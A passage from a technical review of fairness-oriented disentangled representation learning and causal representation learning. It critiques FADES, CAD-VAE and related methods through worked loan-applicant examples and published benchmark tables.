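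$$I(\hat{Y};S \mid z_R) = H(\hat{Y} \mid z_R) - H(\hat{Y} \mid S,z_R),$$

and compute both from a batch of training examples:

1. They combine one person's $z_R$ with the $z_Y$ of everybody in the batch, apply the classifier to each combination and average the predictions. The entropy of this average measures how uncertain Y is when only $z_R$ is known.
2. They repeat the calculation with the $z_Y$ of people in the same group only.
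3. They average each entropy over the batch and subtract the second from the first.

This shortcut is exact only if $z_Y$ does not depend on $z_R$. Suppose $z_R = R$ and $z_Y = Y$. Repayment and group are unrelated among people with the same job status, so the true conditional mutual information is zero. But half of the $z_Y$ values predict repayment across the whole batch, an entropy of 1 bit, while 68% do within group 1, an entropy of 0.904 bits. The batch estimate is therefore the same 0.096 bits as before. It measures the overall dependence between Y and S, which the method was supposed to permit.

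The same case is a counterexample to a step in the argument for FADES. Jang and Wang reason that if Y and S are independent given $z_R$, then $z_Y$ and $z_S$ are independent of each other. With $z_Y = Y$, $z_S = S$ and $z_R = R$, the condition holds, but $z_Y$ and $z_S$ share 0.096 bits of information, and predictions from $z_Y$ have a parity gap of 0.36.

The total-correlation penalty has to enforce independence between the parts, and it does so unconditionally. If that penalty reaches zero, $z_Y$ and $z_S$ are also independent given $z_R$, and so are the predictions computed from them. The new term is then redundant for the predictions. It can still help in practice, because adversaries estimate total correlation imperfectly.

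### What keeps the shared code from absorbing everything

An encoder could satisfy the conditional-independence term by putting both Y and S into $z_R$. Nothing would remain uncertain once $z_R$ was known, so the conditional mutual information would be zero, and $z_Y$ could be empty. The last term of the FADES objective works against this:

$$L_{reg} = -\big[H(\hat{Y} \mid z_R) + H(\hat{S} \mid z_R)\big].$$

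The bottleneck term rewards the encoder when $z_R$ alone leaves Y and S uncertain. Jang and Wang describe it as a bottleneck that restricts $z_R$ to the information Y and S share. For the loan applicants, the uncertainty about Y is zero if $z_R$ contains Y and S, 0.72 bits if it contains R, and 1 bit if it is empty. The term by itself therefore favours an empty $z_R$, and R can stay in $z_R$ only if the other terms counterbalance it.

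In the example, an encoder that empties $z_R$ and sets $z_Y = Y$ and $z_S = S$ improves the bottleneck term by 0.56β but worsens each of the two independence terms by 0.096 bits times its weight. If we ignore reconstruction and the VAE penalty, then with β = 0.5 this change improves the overall objective unless the two weights add up to more than about 2.9. The information that the model treats as shared therefore depends partly on how the developer sets β and the two weights.

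Jang and Wang varied β between 0 and 0.9 on UTKFace, with age over 35 as the target and sex as S, and trained the classifier on $z_Y$ alone. Accuracy and fairness both improved as β rose to 0.5, but above that unfairness rose again. (The paper describes β as decreasing towards 0.5, apparently a slip for "increasing".) They suspect that a small β lets $z_R$ hold too much information, and that a large one puts the shared information back into both $z_Y$ and $z_S$, as in the calculation above. Across the range, accuracy stayed roughly between 0.78 and 0.82 while the odds gap varied between about 0.04 and 0.16, so β affects fairness much more than accuracy.

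### CAD-VAE replaces grouping with opponents

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, use the same four codes but object that estimates from small batches make FADES unstable. Their model keeps the VAE objective, the two main classifiers and the total-correlation penalty. It adds two "opponent" classifiers, one that predicts Y from $z_S$ and one that predicts S from $z_Y$. Training alternates: the opponents learn while the encoder is frozen, and then the encoder learns to make them uncertain by minimising

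$$L_{CMI} = -\big[H(\hat{Y} \mid z_S) + H(\hat{S} \mid z_Y)\big].$$

Ma and colleagues call this direct minimisation of conditional mutual information, but the expression no longer contains $z_R$. Their derivation begins with

$$I(\hat{Y};\hat{S} \mid z_R) \le I(\hat{Y};z_S \mid z_R) = H(\hat{Y} \mid z_R) - H(\hat{Y} \mid z_S,z_R).$$

They write the first relation as an equality, although in general only the inequality holds. This is harmless because minimising an upper bound also limits the quantity it bounds. They then treat $H(\hat{Y} \mid z_R)$ as a constant, although $z_R$ changes whenever the encoder does. Finally, they replace $-H(\hat{Y} \mid z_S,z_R)$ with $-H(\hat{Y} \mid z_S)$, which is never larger. This last step is a problem because the original quantity can stay high while its lower bound falls. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol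 and colleagues (2021) give the same warning about earlier methods that minimise lower bounds on mutual information.

A small example shows how badly the replacement can fail. Let $z_Y$ and $z_S$ be copies of one fair coin and let $z_R$ be a second, independent fair coin. Suppose both classifiers output the exclusive-or of the two coins, so that $\hat{Y}$ always equals $\hat{S}$. Each opponent receives only one coin, so neither can do better than chance, and $L_{CMI}$ is as low as it can be. But given $z_R$, the two predictions share one bit of information, the maximum possible. The total-correlation penalty would detect the copied coin, but the code would then be protected by that penalty rather than by $L_{CMI}$.

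The bound is also loose by design, because the two entropies in the last step differ by $I(\hat{Y};z_R \mid z_S)$, the information $z_R$ adds beyond $z_S$ for predicting Y, and $z_R$ is included to provide that information.

The loss does reduce ordinary leakage. If the opponent is good, raising $H(\hat{S} \mid z_Y)$ lowers $I(z_Y;S)$, much as the "inhibition" term of Ding and colleagues does. This is a sensible goal for a code that should satisfy parity, but the loss is unconditional, so it would penalise $z_Y = Y$ for the loan applicants.

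### The relevance term

To control the content of $z_R$, Ma and colleagues maximise $I(\hat{Y};Y \mid z_R) + I(\hat{S};S \mid z_R)$. The first half is

$$I(\hat{Y};Y \mid z_R) = H(\hat{Y} \mid z_R) - H(\hat{Y} \mid Y,z_R).$$

In FADES, raising the first entropy is the same as applying the bottleneck. For the second entropy, FADES combines a person's $z_R$ with the $z_Y$ of people who have the same label Y, and rewards the encoder if the prediction averaged over these combinations is confident.

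This estimate is wrong for the assignment at the start of this section. $N_Y$ is 1 for 20% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, so its distribution does not depend on Y and the estimate is zero, while the true value is 0.72 bits. If $z_Y$ equals Y, the estimate is 1 bit, the maximum. The term therefore favours a task part that predicts Y without $z_R$. When base rates differ, such a part cannot be independent of S.

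The terms may nevertheless work well together. In the preprint of *CAD-VAE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the model on top of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, using FACET, a dataset for testing fairness in computer vision. Accuracy in the worst group was 70.0% with the full objective, 20.4% without the opponent term and 24.0% without the relevance term. On CelebA, increasing the weight of either term raised accuracy up to a point and then lowered it, while the odds gap kept falling. Ma and colleagues wrote that the penalties were probably removing information about the target itself beyond that point.

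### What the results on smiling faces reveal

The main test of both methods on CelebA is to predict whether a person is smiling, with sex as S. The classifiers for FADES and CAD-VAE receive only $z_Y$. In the table, the CAD-VAE row comes from its published version and the other rows from Jang and Wang.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADES | 0.918 | 0.032 | 0.125 |
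| GVAE | 0.919 | 0.049 | 0.133 |
| FFVAE | 0.891 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| FairDisCo | 0.839 | 0.074 | 0.051 |
| CAD-VAE | 0.939 | 0.021 | 0.065 |

FADES is more accurate than the FFVAE and has less than half the odds gap, but its parity gap is much larger, so which is fairer depends on the criterion. Jang and Wang chose every method's settings for the smallest odds gap, so the comparison favours methods suited to reducing that gap.

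The parity gap also tests the claim that $z_Y$ is free of sensitive information. If $z_Y$ were independent of $z_R$ and $z_S$, and those two parts determined a person's sex, predictions from $z_Y$ would have almost no parity gap, but FADES has a gap of 0.125.

This parity gap should be compared with the difference in smiling rates between men and women in the data. The paper does not report that difference, but it can be estimated from the results. If about half the people smile, an accuracy of 0.918 means the true positive rate is about 0.84 higher than the false positive rate. Under exactly equal odds, the parity gap would be 0.84 times the difference in smiling rates, so that difference would be about 0.15. Allowing for the remaining odds gap of 0.032, it could be between about 0.11 and 0.19. A perfect classifier's parity gap would equal this difference, so FADES preserves most of it.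 Its $z_Y$ behaves like a code for equalized odds, which retains the information about sex that comes with predicting smiling accurately.

The total-correlation penalty may have missed this dependence. If the groups were equally large and $z_Y$ contained no more information about sex than these predictions do, even the best adversary would be right only 53% of the time.

The dependence is clearer when the target is more closely tied to sex. With attractiveness as Y, the CAD-VAE preprint reports a parity gap of 0.290 and an odds gap of 0.268 for CAD-VAE, compared with 0.346 and 0.308 for FADES. Both methods have a smaller odds gap than the FFVAE (0.359), but none of the three codes comes close to satisfying either criterion.

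By the same arithmetic, CAD-VAE's published figures for smiling look doubtful. An accuracy of 0.939 with gaps of 0.021 and 0.065 is possible only if smiling rates differ by less than about 0.10. Ma and colleagues' own run of FADES, in the same table and on the same task, requires a difference of at least 0.12, so the two rows probably can't both be right. The preprint gave CAD-VAE an accuracy of 0.923, the same odds gap and a parity gap of 0.112, which is consistent with the FADES results. Until someone reproduces the published result, the improvement in parity on CelebA is uncertain.

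Evidence from other datasets is mixed.

| Dataset (S) | Method | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (sex) | FADES | 0.802 | 0.057 | 0.102 |
| | FFVAE | 0.767 | 0.271 | 0.206 |
| | CAD-VAE | 0.828 | 0.045 | 0.137 |
| Adult (sex) | FADES | 0.845 | 0.096 | 0.162 |
| | FFVAE | 0.802 | 0.063 | 0.092 |

On UTKFace, FADES is clearly better than the FFVAE in all three columns. On Adult, the FFVAE has smaller gaps but lower accuracy.

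Ma and colleagues also tested CAD-VAE on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. The target is the digit and S is the colour. When 70% of the training images followed the pattern, CAD-VAE had an accuracy of 0.984, an odds gap of 0.076 and a parity gap of 0.108. The figures for the competing methods are less reliable. For FairDisCo and FairFactorVAE, a variant of FactorVAE, both gaps are identical to those Jang and Wang reported for Adult, and most of the others are very close. This suggests an error in the table, and it appears in both the preprint and the published version. A harder test, with 95% of the images following the pattern, does not have this problem. CAD-VAE's accuracy in that test was 0.867 and its odds gap was 0.141, compared with 0.782 and 0.174 for FADES.

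Edited images are also evidence that $z_R$ holds shared features. When Jang and Wang replaced only the sensitive part of a face's code, makeup and moustaches mostly did not change. When they also replaced $z_R$, the decoder added makeup to faces it turned into women and moustaches to faces it turned into men. CAD-VAE produced similar images. These are selected examples, but they fit the intended division of the code better than the women with moustaches that the FFVAE produced.

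### Conditioning on recorded labels

Other methods condition on labels in the data, which avoids the question of what a learned $z_R$ contains. Funke and colleagues give each labelled attribute its own part of the code and require that part to be independent of all the others among examples with the same value of the attribute. For two attributes this means

$$I(z_Y;z_S \mid Y) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(z_Y;z_S \mid S) = 0.$$

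Their first example has two Gaussian attributes with a correlation of 0.8, like height and foot length in the earlier example. A linear model estimates each attribute from two noisy measurements, one of each attribute. Judging by the results, the noise variance is 0.1, not the 0.01 given in the text.

| Training goal | Variance explained, correlated data | Variance explained, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
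| Accuracy only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy and independent parts | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy and conditionally independent parts | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The first model partly infers each attribute from the other's measurement. This reduces the effect of noise in the correlated data but causes errors when the correlation disappears. Requiring full independence gives worse results in both populations. With the conditional requirement, the model estimates height from the height measurement alone, so it performs just as well when the correlation shifts, though it does one percentage point worse than the first model on the correlated data.

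For images, Funke and colleagues train a discriminator on shuffled codes, as the FFVAE does, but they shuffle only among examples with the same label. Among smiling people, for instance, they combine one person's $z_Y$ with another's $z_S$. The method needs discrete labels, and it needs more computation as the number of attributes and their values grows. Funke and colleagues chose not to use a VAE because its objective pushes all coordinates towards independence, which conflicts with the weaker requirement of conditional independence, and this conflict is present in both FADES and CAD-VAE.

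In one experiment, the researchers selected CelebA photographs so that most men smiled and most women did not. A network trained only for accuracy failed to recognise 49% of the non-smiling men, who were rare in the training data. With the conditional penalty, the figure was 25%. The model with fully independent parts did well on data with the correlation reversed but poorly on data like its training set.

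*Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation* (Hwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) targets equalized odds directly by requiring $z \perp S \mid Y$. The method uses two discriminators. Each compares a person's own code with the code of someone else in the batch who has the same Y. One discriminator receives the code and Y, while the other also receives S. If the code contains no information about S beyond what is in Y, receiving S gives no advantage. The encoder's penalty is the squared difference between the two discriminators' losses.

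Their synthetic test uses images of four blurred spots. The intensity of the pair on one diagonal is legitimate evidence about Y, and the intensity of the other pair is the protected attribute. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 0.94 and a squared distance correlation of 0.432 between its code and the protected intensity. Applying the constraint only to the final prediction reduced accuracy to 0.87 and the correlation to 0.298, while applying it to the code gave an accuracy of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.055.

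The highest accuracy possible from the legitimate pair alone is 0.875, because the best strategy where the two classes overlap is to guess the more common one. Hwa and colleagues put this maximum at 0.83, which makes the last result look ideal. Compared with 0.875, the constraint on the code lowered accuracy by a few points, but it removed far more of the dependence than the constraint on the prediction did.

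They also predicted sex from 1,270 face photographs, with skin type as S, using a diffusion autoencoder, a model that rebuilds images by gradually removing noise. Constraining the code raised balanced accuracy from 93.0% to 96.6% and lowered the average gap in true positive rates across skin types from 11.5 to 5.0 points. BR-Net, an existing adversarial method, had a gap of 5.3 points. Constraining the whole code made generated faces less realistic, so for image generation they constrained only one part and trained the rest to predict skin type. This again splits the code in two, but requires conditional rather than unconditional independence.

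For the loan applicants, conditioning on Y allows $z_Y$ to equal Y, which gives a parity gap of 0.36, but does not allow it to include job status as well. Among repayers, 94% of group 1 and only 50% of group 0 have permanent jobs, so job status would give information about the group even when repayment is known. The condition determines what $z_Y$ may keep, regardless of how training fills $z_R$.

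Funke and colleagues note that their method requires someone to know in advance which correlations a model should not use. The rule also depends on accurate labels, and neither method can detect bias in Y itself. In the earlier example with 50 reliable applicants in each group, a code that exactly reproduced the biased repayment records would satisfy both conditions.

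## Recovering factors that depend on one another

The methods in the last section still require some form of independence, if only among people with the same label or the same $z_R$. Causal representation learning drops this requirement. It tries to recover the variables that produced the data without removing the dependence between them. It assumes instead that the mechanisms, the rules by which each variable arises from its direct causes, are independent, meaning that one can change while the others stay the same.

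In the loan example, suppose that group membership S affects who gets a permanent job R, and that job status affects repayment Y. The joint distribution is then a product of three mechanisms:

$$P(S,R,Y) = P(S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(Y \mid R).$$

At first, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have permanent jobs. Then employers start to hire from both groups equally, and half of each group has a permanent job. Only $P(R \mid S)$ has changed. People with permanent jobs still repay 80% of the time and people without them 20%, but half of each group repays, so S and Y are now independent. A code with separate coordinates for S, R and Y describes the applicants equally well before and after the change.

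*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021), the published version of their study of correlated images, gives a similar reason for wanting such codes. If everyone in a training set has the same sex and a similar age, a code that separates height from foot length should still work for people of another sex or age.

Without independence, however, the factors are harder to identify. Assuming independence rules out many codes, though not rotated ones. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that without this assumption, any invertible function of the true factors gives a code that reconstructs the data perfectly. Narrowing down the candidates then requires other information, and researchers have tried using the combinations of values that occur in the data, small numbers of labels,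 pairs of related observations, and datasets in which some mechanism has changed.

### Every combination must be possible

The support of a distribution is the set of values with a probability or density above zero. It is factorized if

$$\text{supp}(z_1,\dots,z_k) = \text{supp}(z_1) \times \dots \times \text{supp}(z_k),$$

which means that every combination of values that the factors take separately is possible, though some may be rare. Roth and colleagues give the example of a cow on sand, which is unlikely but not impossible.

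The loan table satisfies this condition because every combination of group and repayment occurs, even though the two are dependent. If nobody in group 0 repaid, one of the four combinations would be missing and the condition would fail.

Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derive factorized support from causal assumptions. Their preprint appeared in 2021, and Roth and colleagues, who did not know of it at first, reached the same condition by relaxing independence. Wang and Jordan start from Suter and colleagues' definition, in which disentangled factors do not affect each other but may have common causes C. They add a positivity condition, that every value of C leaves every value of each factor possible. Observing one factor therefore rules out no value of C. Since every value of C also allows every value of the other factors, the observation rules out none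 of those values either, so the support is factorized.

Positivity can fail for the kind of attribute that matters in fairness. Wang and Jordan's example is skin colour and skin texture. If C includes detailed genetic information, it probably restricts which skin colours are possible. Positivity also fails in a sample they drew from CelebA, where moustaches and goatees appear only on men.

Factors that affect each other can also have factorized support, as S and Y do if group membership affects repayment through jobs. Seeing every combination of S and Y in the data is therefore no evidence that group membership has no effect on repayment.

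Suppose that height and foot length both range from 0 to 1 and that all combinations occur, so a scatter plot of the two fills a square. A mixed code made of their sum and difference fills a square standing on one corner. If the sum is 1, the difference can be anything from −1 to 1, but if the sum is 2, the difference must be 0. The range of one coordinate depends on the other, which violates the condition however strongly height and foot length are correlated. The condition rules out this code because the factors are bounded. In the earlier example with Gaussian factors, every rotated code could take any pair of values, so the condition would not rule out any of them.

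### The Hausdorff criterion

Roth and colleagues turn factorized support into a training penalty, the Hausdorff Factorized Support criterion (HFS). The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. The computation has five steps:

1. Encode a batch of examples, using the encoder's output without noise.
2. For two coordinates i and j, combine every value of i in the batch with every value of j, including values from different examples.
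3. For each combination, find the distance to the nearest pair of values that a real example has.
4. Keep the largest of these distances.
5. Repeat this for all pairs of coordinates and add up the results.

If $Z_i$ is the set of values of coordinate i in the batch and $Z_{ij}$ is the set of pairs that real examples have, the penalty is

$$\hat{d} = \sum_{i<j}\; \max_{u \in Z_i \times Z_j}\; \min_{v \in Z_{ij}} \lVert u - v \rVert.$$

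The second step resembles the shuffling used to estimate total correlation, but the penalty does not depend on how often each combination occurs. For a code equal to (Y, S), the penalty is zero if the batch contains all four kinds of applicant. If the batch contains no applicants from group 0 who repay, the combination (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the nearest real code, and the penalty is 1.

An encoder could reduce the penalty to zero by giving everybody the same code. The full objective therefore includes the reconstruction error:

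$$\gamma\,\hat{d} + \text{reconstruction error} + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

With γ = 0 this is the β-VAE. With β = 0 the independent prior disappears, and only the support penalty and reconstruction remain.

Roth and colleagues compare pairs of coordinates because the number of combinations of all coordinates grows exponentially and no realistic dataset contains them all. In their tests with one correlated pair of factors, the pairwise penalty had a DCI disentanglement score of 55.9 out of 100, slightly below the 56.8 for a version that sampled 800,000 combinations of all coordinates. With three correlated pairs, the pairwise penalty did better, at 48.0 against 40.9.

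It can miss a dependence among three coordinates. If the third is the exclusive-or of the other two, every pair of coordinates has all four combinations, but only four of the eight triples occur. The same pattern occurred in the classifier that approved only Black men and white women, which was fair by race and by gender when each was considered separately.

Rare combinations are also difficult to handle. A combination that makes up 1% of the data is missing from about half of all batches of 64, so the penalty may treat it as impossible. This could affect the few reliable borrowers in a group that mostly defaults.

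### Results with more than 20,000 models

The experiments covered up to 14 correlation settings on three image collections, with more than 20,000 models in all. Each cell gives the β-VAE's median DCI score from the earlier table, followed by its score with the support penalty added.

| Training images | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 70.7 → 91.2 | 32.2 → 49.9 | 25.6 → 32.8 |
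| One pair | 71.6 → 80.9 | 9.5 → 19.7 | 20.5 → 28.4 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 → 67.6 | 7.5 → 17.3 | 23.6 → 28.0 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 → 47.9 | – | 11.6 → 14.3 |
| One factor with all others | 38.0 → 63.5 | 11.4 → 15.8 | 11.8 → 16.1 |

The penalty helped in every setting. Roth and colleagues report relative DCI gains of up to 61% over standard methods, though some gains calculated from the medians are larger, such as 67% on Shapes3D when one factor is correlated with all the others. In that setting, the gain was smaller for β-TC-VAE, a stronger baseline, whose score rose from 49.9 to 61.5.

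The table supports only limited conclusions about dependent factors. The penalty also helped when the factors were independent, so its advantage can't come only from dropping a false assumption. Correlation still lowered scores considerably. On Shapes3D, the score with the penalty fell from 91.2 without correlation to 47.9 with three correlated pairs. The figures also come from well-tuned models, and computing DCI requires labels for the true factors. The penalty's value on the training data can partly replace those labels because it was correlated with the usual disentanglement scores, though less so when the training factors were strongly correlated.

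Wang and Jordan tested a similar measure, the independence-of-support score, as a way to recognise a good code without labels. They took images whose factors had correlations above 0.8 and compared the true factors with nonlinear mixtures of them. The score identified the true factors in 98.0% of comparisons on dSprites and 89.2% on Cars3D. Total correlation did so in only 16.2% and 9.0%, so choosing the code with the lower total correlation on these two datasets would usually have meant choosing the mixture. On MPI3D, total correlation identified the true factors in 85.8% of comparisons.

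### When factorized support is not enough

The loan table satisfies the factorized support condition, but the condition doesn't determine the code. Another possible code has the coordinates S and the exclusive-or of Y and S, which is 1 for defaulters in group 1 and repayers in group 0. All four combinations of these coordinates also occur, and the coordinates are independent because the second is 1 for 32% of each group. Once a user deletes S, however, the second coordinate predicts repayment no better than chance. An independence penalty would be lower for this code than for the disentangled one. Factorized support improves on this by permitting both codes, but another criterion is needed to choose between them.

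Continuous factors have the same problem if the code may be any nonlinear function of them. The preprint, *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), presented factorized support as sufficient to identify the factors. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2021), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, replied with a counterexample. Two factors fill a square from −1 to 1. Inside a circle of radius c, which fits within the square, each point rotates about the centre by the angle

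$$a\,(\lVert z \rVert - c),$$

where a is any nonzero number. Points on the circle and outside it stay where they are. The twist is continuous and reversible, and the square keeps its shape, but inside the circle each new coordinate mixes both factors.

Wang and Jordan added an assumption in 2022, but Ghosh and colleagues said its implications for the data-generating process were unclear. The final version of the paper acknowledges that factorized support alone is usually insufficient.

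Factorized support is sufficient if something else has already reduced the possible codes to linear mixtures of the factors. Ahuja and colleagues prove this reduction when the observation is a polynomial function of the factors and the decoder is a polynomial of the same degree. Take a single factor z, a degree of two and a code $\hat{z}$. Since the decoder reproduces the data exactly, both $\hat{z}$ and $\hat{z}^2$ must be polynomials in z of degree two at most. If $\hat{z}$ had degree two, $\hat{z}^2$ would have degree four, so $\hat{z}$ must be a linear function of z. With several factors, the same reasoning leaves only linear mixtures plus constants. Factorized support then rules out the mixtures, as it did for the tilted square, and each factor is identifiable up to order, shift and scale.

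The proof allows the factors to depend on one another, but each observation must have at least as many measurements as the polynomial has terms, unless most of the coefficients are zero. Photographs and credit files are not exact polynomial functions of their factors. For functions that a polynomial can approximate, Ahuja and colleagues prove only an approximate version of the linear step.

### Repairs with labels and pairs

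A few labels can separate factors after training. Träuble and colleagues took encoders that had mixed an object's size with the viewing angle. They used a small set of labelled images to find the two coordinates most useful for predicting these factors, fitted a linear regression from those coordinates to the factors, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. In the example with height and foot length, the regression would only have to learn the four coefficients that turn size and difference back into the two measurements.

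With the strongest correlation, 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15. Encoders trained without correlation scored 0.08. With the next strongest correlation, 100 labels reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.10.

The linear repair fails if the encoder has spread the two factors over more than two coordinates, or mixed other factors into them. It also fails for categories with no natural order, such as colour and ethnicity. A small neural network can replace the regression. With 1,000 labels, it reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. In these tests, the researchers sampled the labelled images so that the factors were independent. A lender who copied the procedure would need labels for equal numbers of repayers from groups 0 and 1, and would have to record S to find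 them.

Training on pairs of observations can separate the factors. Träuble and colleagues used pairs of images that differed in one randomly chosen factor, without labels showing which one. Their method is a variant of the one that Locatello, Poole and colleagues developed for independent factors. The pairs rule out size and difference coordinates just as they ruled out rotated ones.

Even these pairs preserved the correlation. When one of the two correlated factors changed, the researchers drew its new value from those that usually accompany the other factor's value, so the change was typically small. The encoders still often reached a perfect DCI score, whatever the strength of the correlation. Unfairness between the correlated factors fell sharply, occasionally to zero. These results come from 360 models and another 1,020 whose pairs simulated interventions. In some of those, one factor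 caused the other, so only changing the cause could break the correlation.

Pairs can overcome the pressure towards mixed codes that Proposition 1 describes, but only if there is some variation that the correlation does not explain. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of foot length among people of the same height is still 60% of that in the whole population. If height completely determined foot length, no pair could differ in foot length alone.

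### What stays the same across two views

Pairs can also reveal whole blocks of factors. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors into content c, which is the same in both views of an object, and style s, which may change:

$$x = f(c,s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c,\tilde{s}).$$

For example, the second view could be the same photograph with altered colours. The factors within each block may depend on each other, and content may affect style.

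The theorems state conditions under which the content block is identifiable up to an invertible function. One training method makes the codes of the two views as similar as possible, which removes style factors that change between the views, since any trace of them would make the codes differ. The method also keeps the codes of different examples spread out so that the encoder doesn't discard content as well.

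The proofs assume continuous factors, a smooth and invertible function f, and content that is exactly the same in both views. A style factor that never changed would count as content. The result applies only to the content block as a whole, so the code may mix the individual factors within it in any invertible way.

### Interventions and changing environments

An intervention provides different information because it breaks or alters the link between a variable and its causes. Ahuja and colleagues begin with interventions that hold one factor constant. They require one coordinate of the code to be constant throughout the intervention data, but do not tell the encoder which factor the intervention fixed or at what value.

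With a polynomial decoder, the earlier argument leaves

$$\hat{z}_k = e z_i + a^\top z_{-i} + b,$$

where $z_i$ is the fixed factor and $z_{-i}$ are the others. Both $\hat{z}_k$ and $z_i$ are constant during the intervention, while the other factors vary in every direction. This is possible only if a is zero, so the coordinate contains the fixed factor and nothing else. The table summarises these and related results.

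| Data | Further condition | What is identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Polynomial decoder | Linear mixtures of all factors |
| Ordinary data | Polynomial decoder, factorized support | Each factor, up to order, shift and scale |
| Interventions that fix a factor | Polynomial decoder | The fixed factor, up to shift and scale |
| Many such interventions on the same factor | Smooth, invertible decoder | The fixed factor, approximately, up to an invertible function |
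| Interventions that change a factor's mechanism | Polynomial decoder; the factor's range no longer depends on its causes | Small blocks of factors |

None of these results assumes a particular distribution or causal graph, but they require either the restriction on the decoder or a large number of interventions.

Later work relaxes other requirements. According to *Concept Modulation Models*, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) allow general nonlinear decoders and unknown intervention targets if the latent causal model is linear and Gaussian and each intervention affects one variable. *Concept Modulation Models* also describes a result by Brehmer and colleagues (2022) that uses observations of the same case before and after a random, unknown intervention.

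*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most general results. It proves that the whole causal graph, including the directions of the arrows, is identifiable from several datasets, called environments, that differ in their mechanisms. The environments must share the causal graph and the function from factors to observations, which can be any smooth, invertible function. Researchers don't need to know which mechanisms differ, several may change at once, and the changes need not cut a variable off from its causes.

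The assumptions are still demanding. Each variable must equal a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, whose spread may also depend on the causes. These functions cannot be linear in every environment, and the mechanisms must vary in sufficiently different ways. The theorem also needs many environments, at least

$$3n + 3E + T - 2K + 1.$$

Here n is the number of latent variables, and K is the number that don't affect any others. E and T are the numbers of edges and triangles in an undirected version of the graph, which also links any two causes of the same variable. For three variables in a chain, such as group → job → repayment, this gives 14 environments.

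Even then, the recovered version of a variable may mix in some of its direct causes, namely those that also directly affect everything the variable affects. If a variable has no effects, all its direct causes meet this condition. Repayment has no effects in the loan example, so its recovered version may mix in job status. If group membership affected repayment directly, the theorem would allow the recovered version to mix in group membership too, which a fair code has to avoid. The simulations with three latent variables show this effect, with the last variable in a chain recovered less cleanly than the other two.

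Other recent work is aimed at reducing the amount of data needed. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) considers a linear causal model with interventions on several variables at once. In principle, the number of environments needed can then grow more slowly than the number of variables, whereas with interventions on single variables it grows in proportion. According to the paper, estimation methods with guarantees have also developed more slowly than proofs of identifiability, which usually assume unlimited data.

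### Data about sex and ethnicity

Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to intervene on a person's sex or race. No one can photograph the same person twice with only their ethnicity changed. An editor can swap the pronouns in a biography, but this changes how the text presents the person, not any effects of sex on their career. Counterfactual fairness concerns those effects too.

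Selecting data can sometimes substitute for an intervention on S. The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues also covers data selected for having the same value of one factor, such as images with the same background colour. A lender could therefore select all applicants aged 40 and use them as if an intervention had set their age. The theorem doesn't cover selecting all women, because it assumes continuous factors and a yes-or-no attribute isn't continuous. The results of von Kügelgen and colleagues and of Ng and colleagues also assume continuous factors, so none of the three directly covers sex or ethnicity as categories.

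Environments are easier to find than interventions, because hiring practices and the make-up of the applicant pool already differ between regions and years, and nobody has to change an applicant's group. But the link between the factors and the recorded features must stay the same across environments. This is plausible for photographs from similar cameras but less so for credit files, because banks in different countries record different things.

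Fairness may also need less than the recovery of every factor. If a bank always deletes the whole sensitive part, it doesn't matter whether sex and age are mixed inside that part, or whether income and savings are mixed in the rest. All that matters is that the two blocks are separate. An invertible function h within a block leaves its information about S unchanged:

$$I(h(c);S) = I(c;S).$$

The guarantee of von Kügelgen and colleagues would therefore be strong enough if the pairs separated the sensitive factors from those the task needs. Two photographs of the same person do this only for some tasks. They share sex, ethnicity and face shape, and differ in expression and lighting, so the content block holds the sensitive attributes and every other permanent trait. A user can discard the whole block to recognise smiles, but not to diagnose a chronic disease. And the theorem identifies only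 the content block, so it doesn't guarantee that a separate code for expressions is free of information about sex.

### A recovered factor can still reveal the group

If one of these methods succeeds completely, it gives a code with $z_Y = Y$ and $z_S = S$. This code satisfies equalized odds and stays accurate when the correlation between group and repayment changes.

But Y still depends on S after it is recovered. A lender who deletes $z_S$ and approves everyone who will repay still has the full parity gap of 0.36. To reach demographic parity, the lender would have to alter $z_Y$ after recovering it, for instance by merging applicants into the earlier three-valued code, and accept the resulting errors.

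## Using a causal model to decide which dependence to remove

A lender who has recovered job status R and repayment Y still has to decide whether loan decisions may depend on them. One approach is to remove only the dependence that group membership S causes. This requires a causal graph, and more than one graph can fit the same data.

### Two graphs behind one table

Suppose S records whether an applicant has a permanent residence permit (S = 1) or not (S = 0). If employers prefer people with permits, S affects who gets a permanent job (R), so the graph is S → R → Y and R is a descendant of S. If the authorities instead grant permits mainly to people who already have permanent jobs, the graph is S ← R → Y and R is a common cause of S and Y.

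Both graphs fit the loan data, in which 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have permanent jobs, because

$$P(S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(Y \mid R) = P(R)\,P(S \mid R)\,P(Y \mid R).$$

More records of the same kind would not help the lender choose between them. The choice matters for counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness*. It requires a decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to another group:

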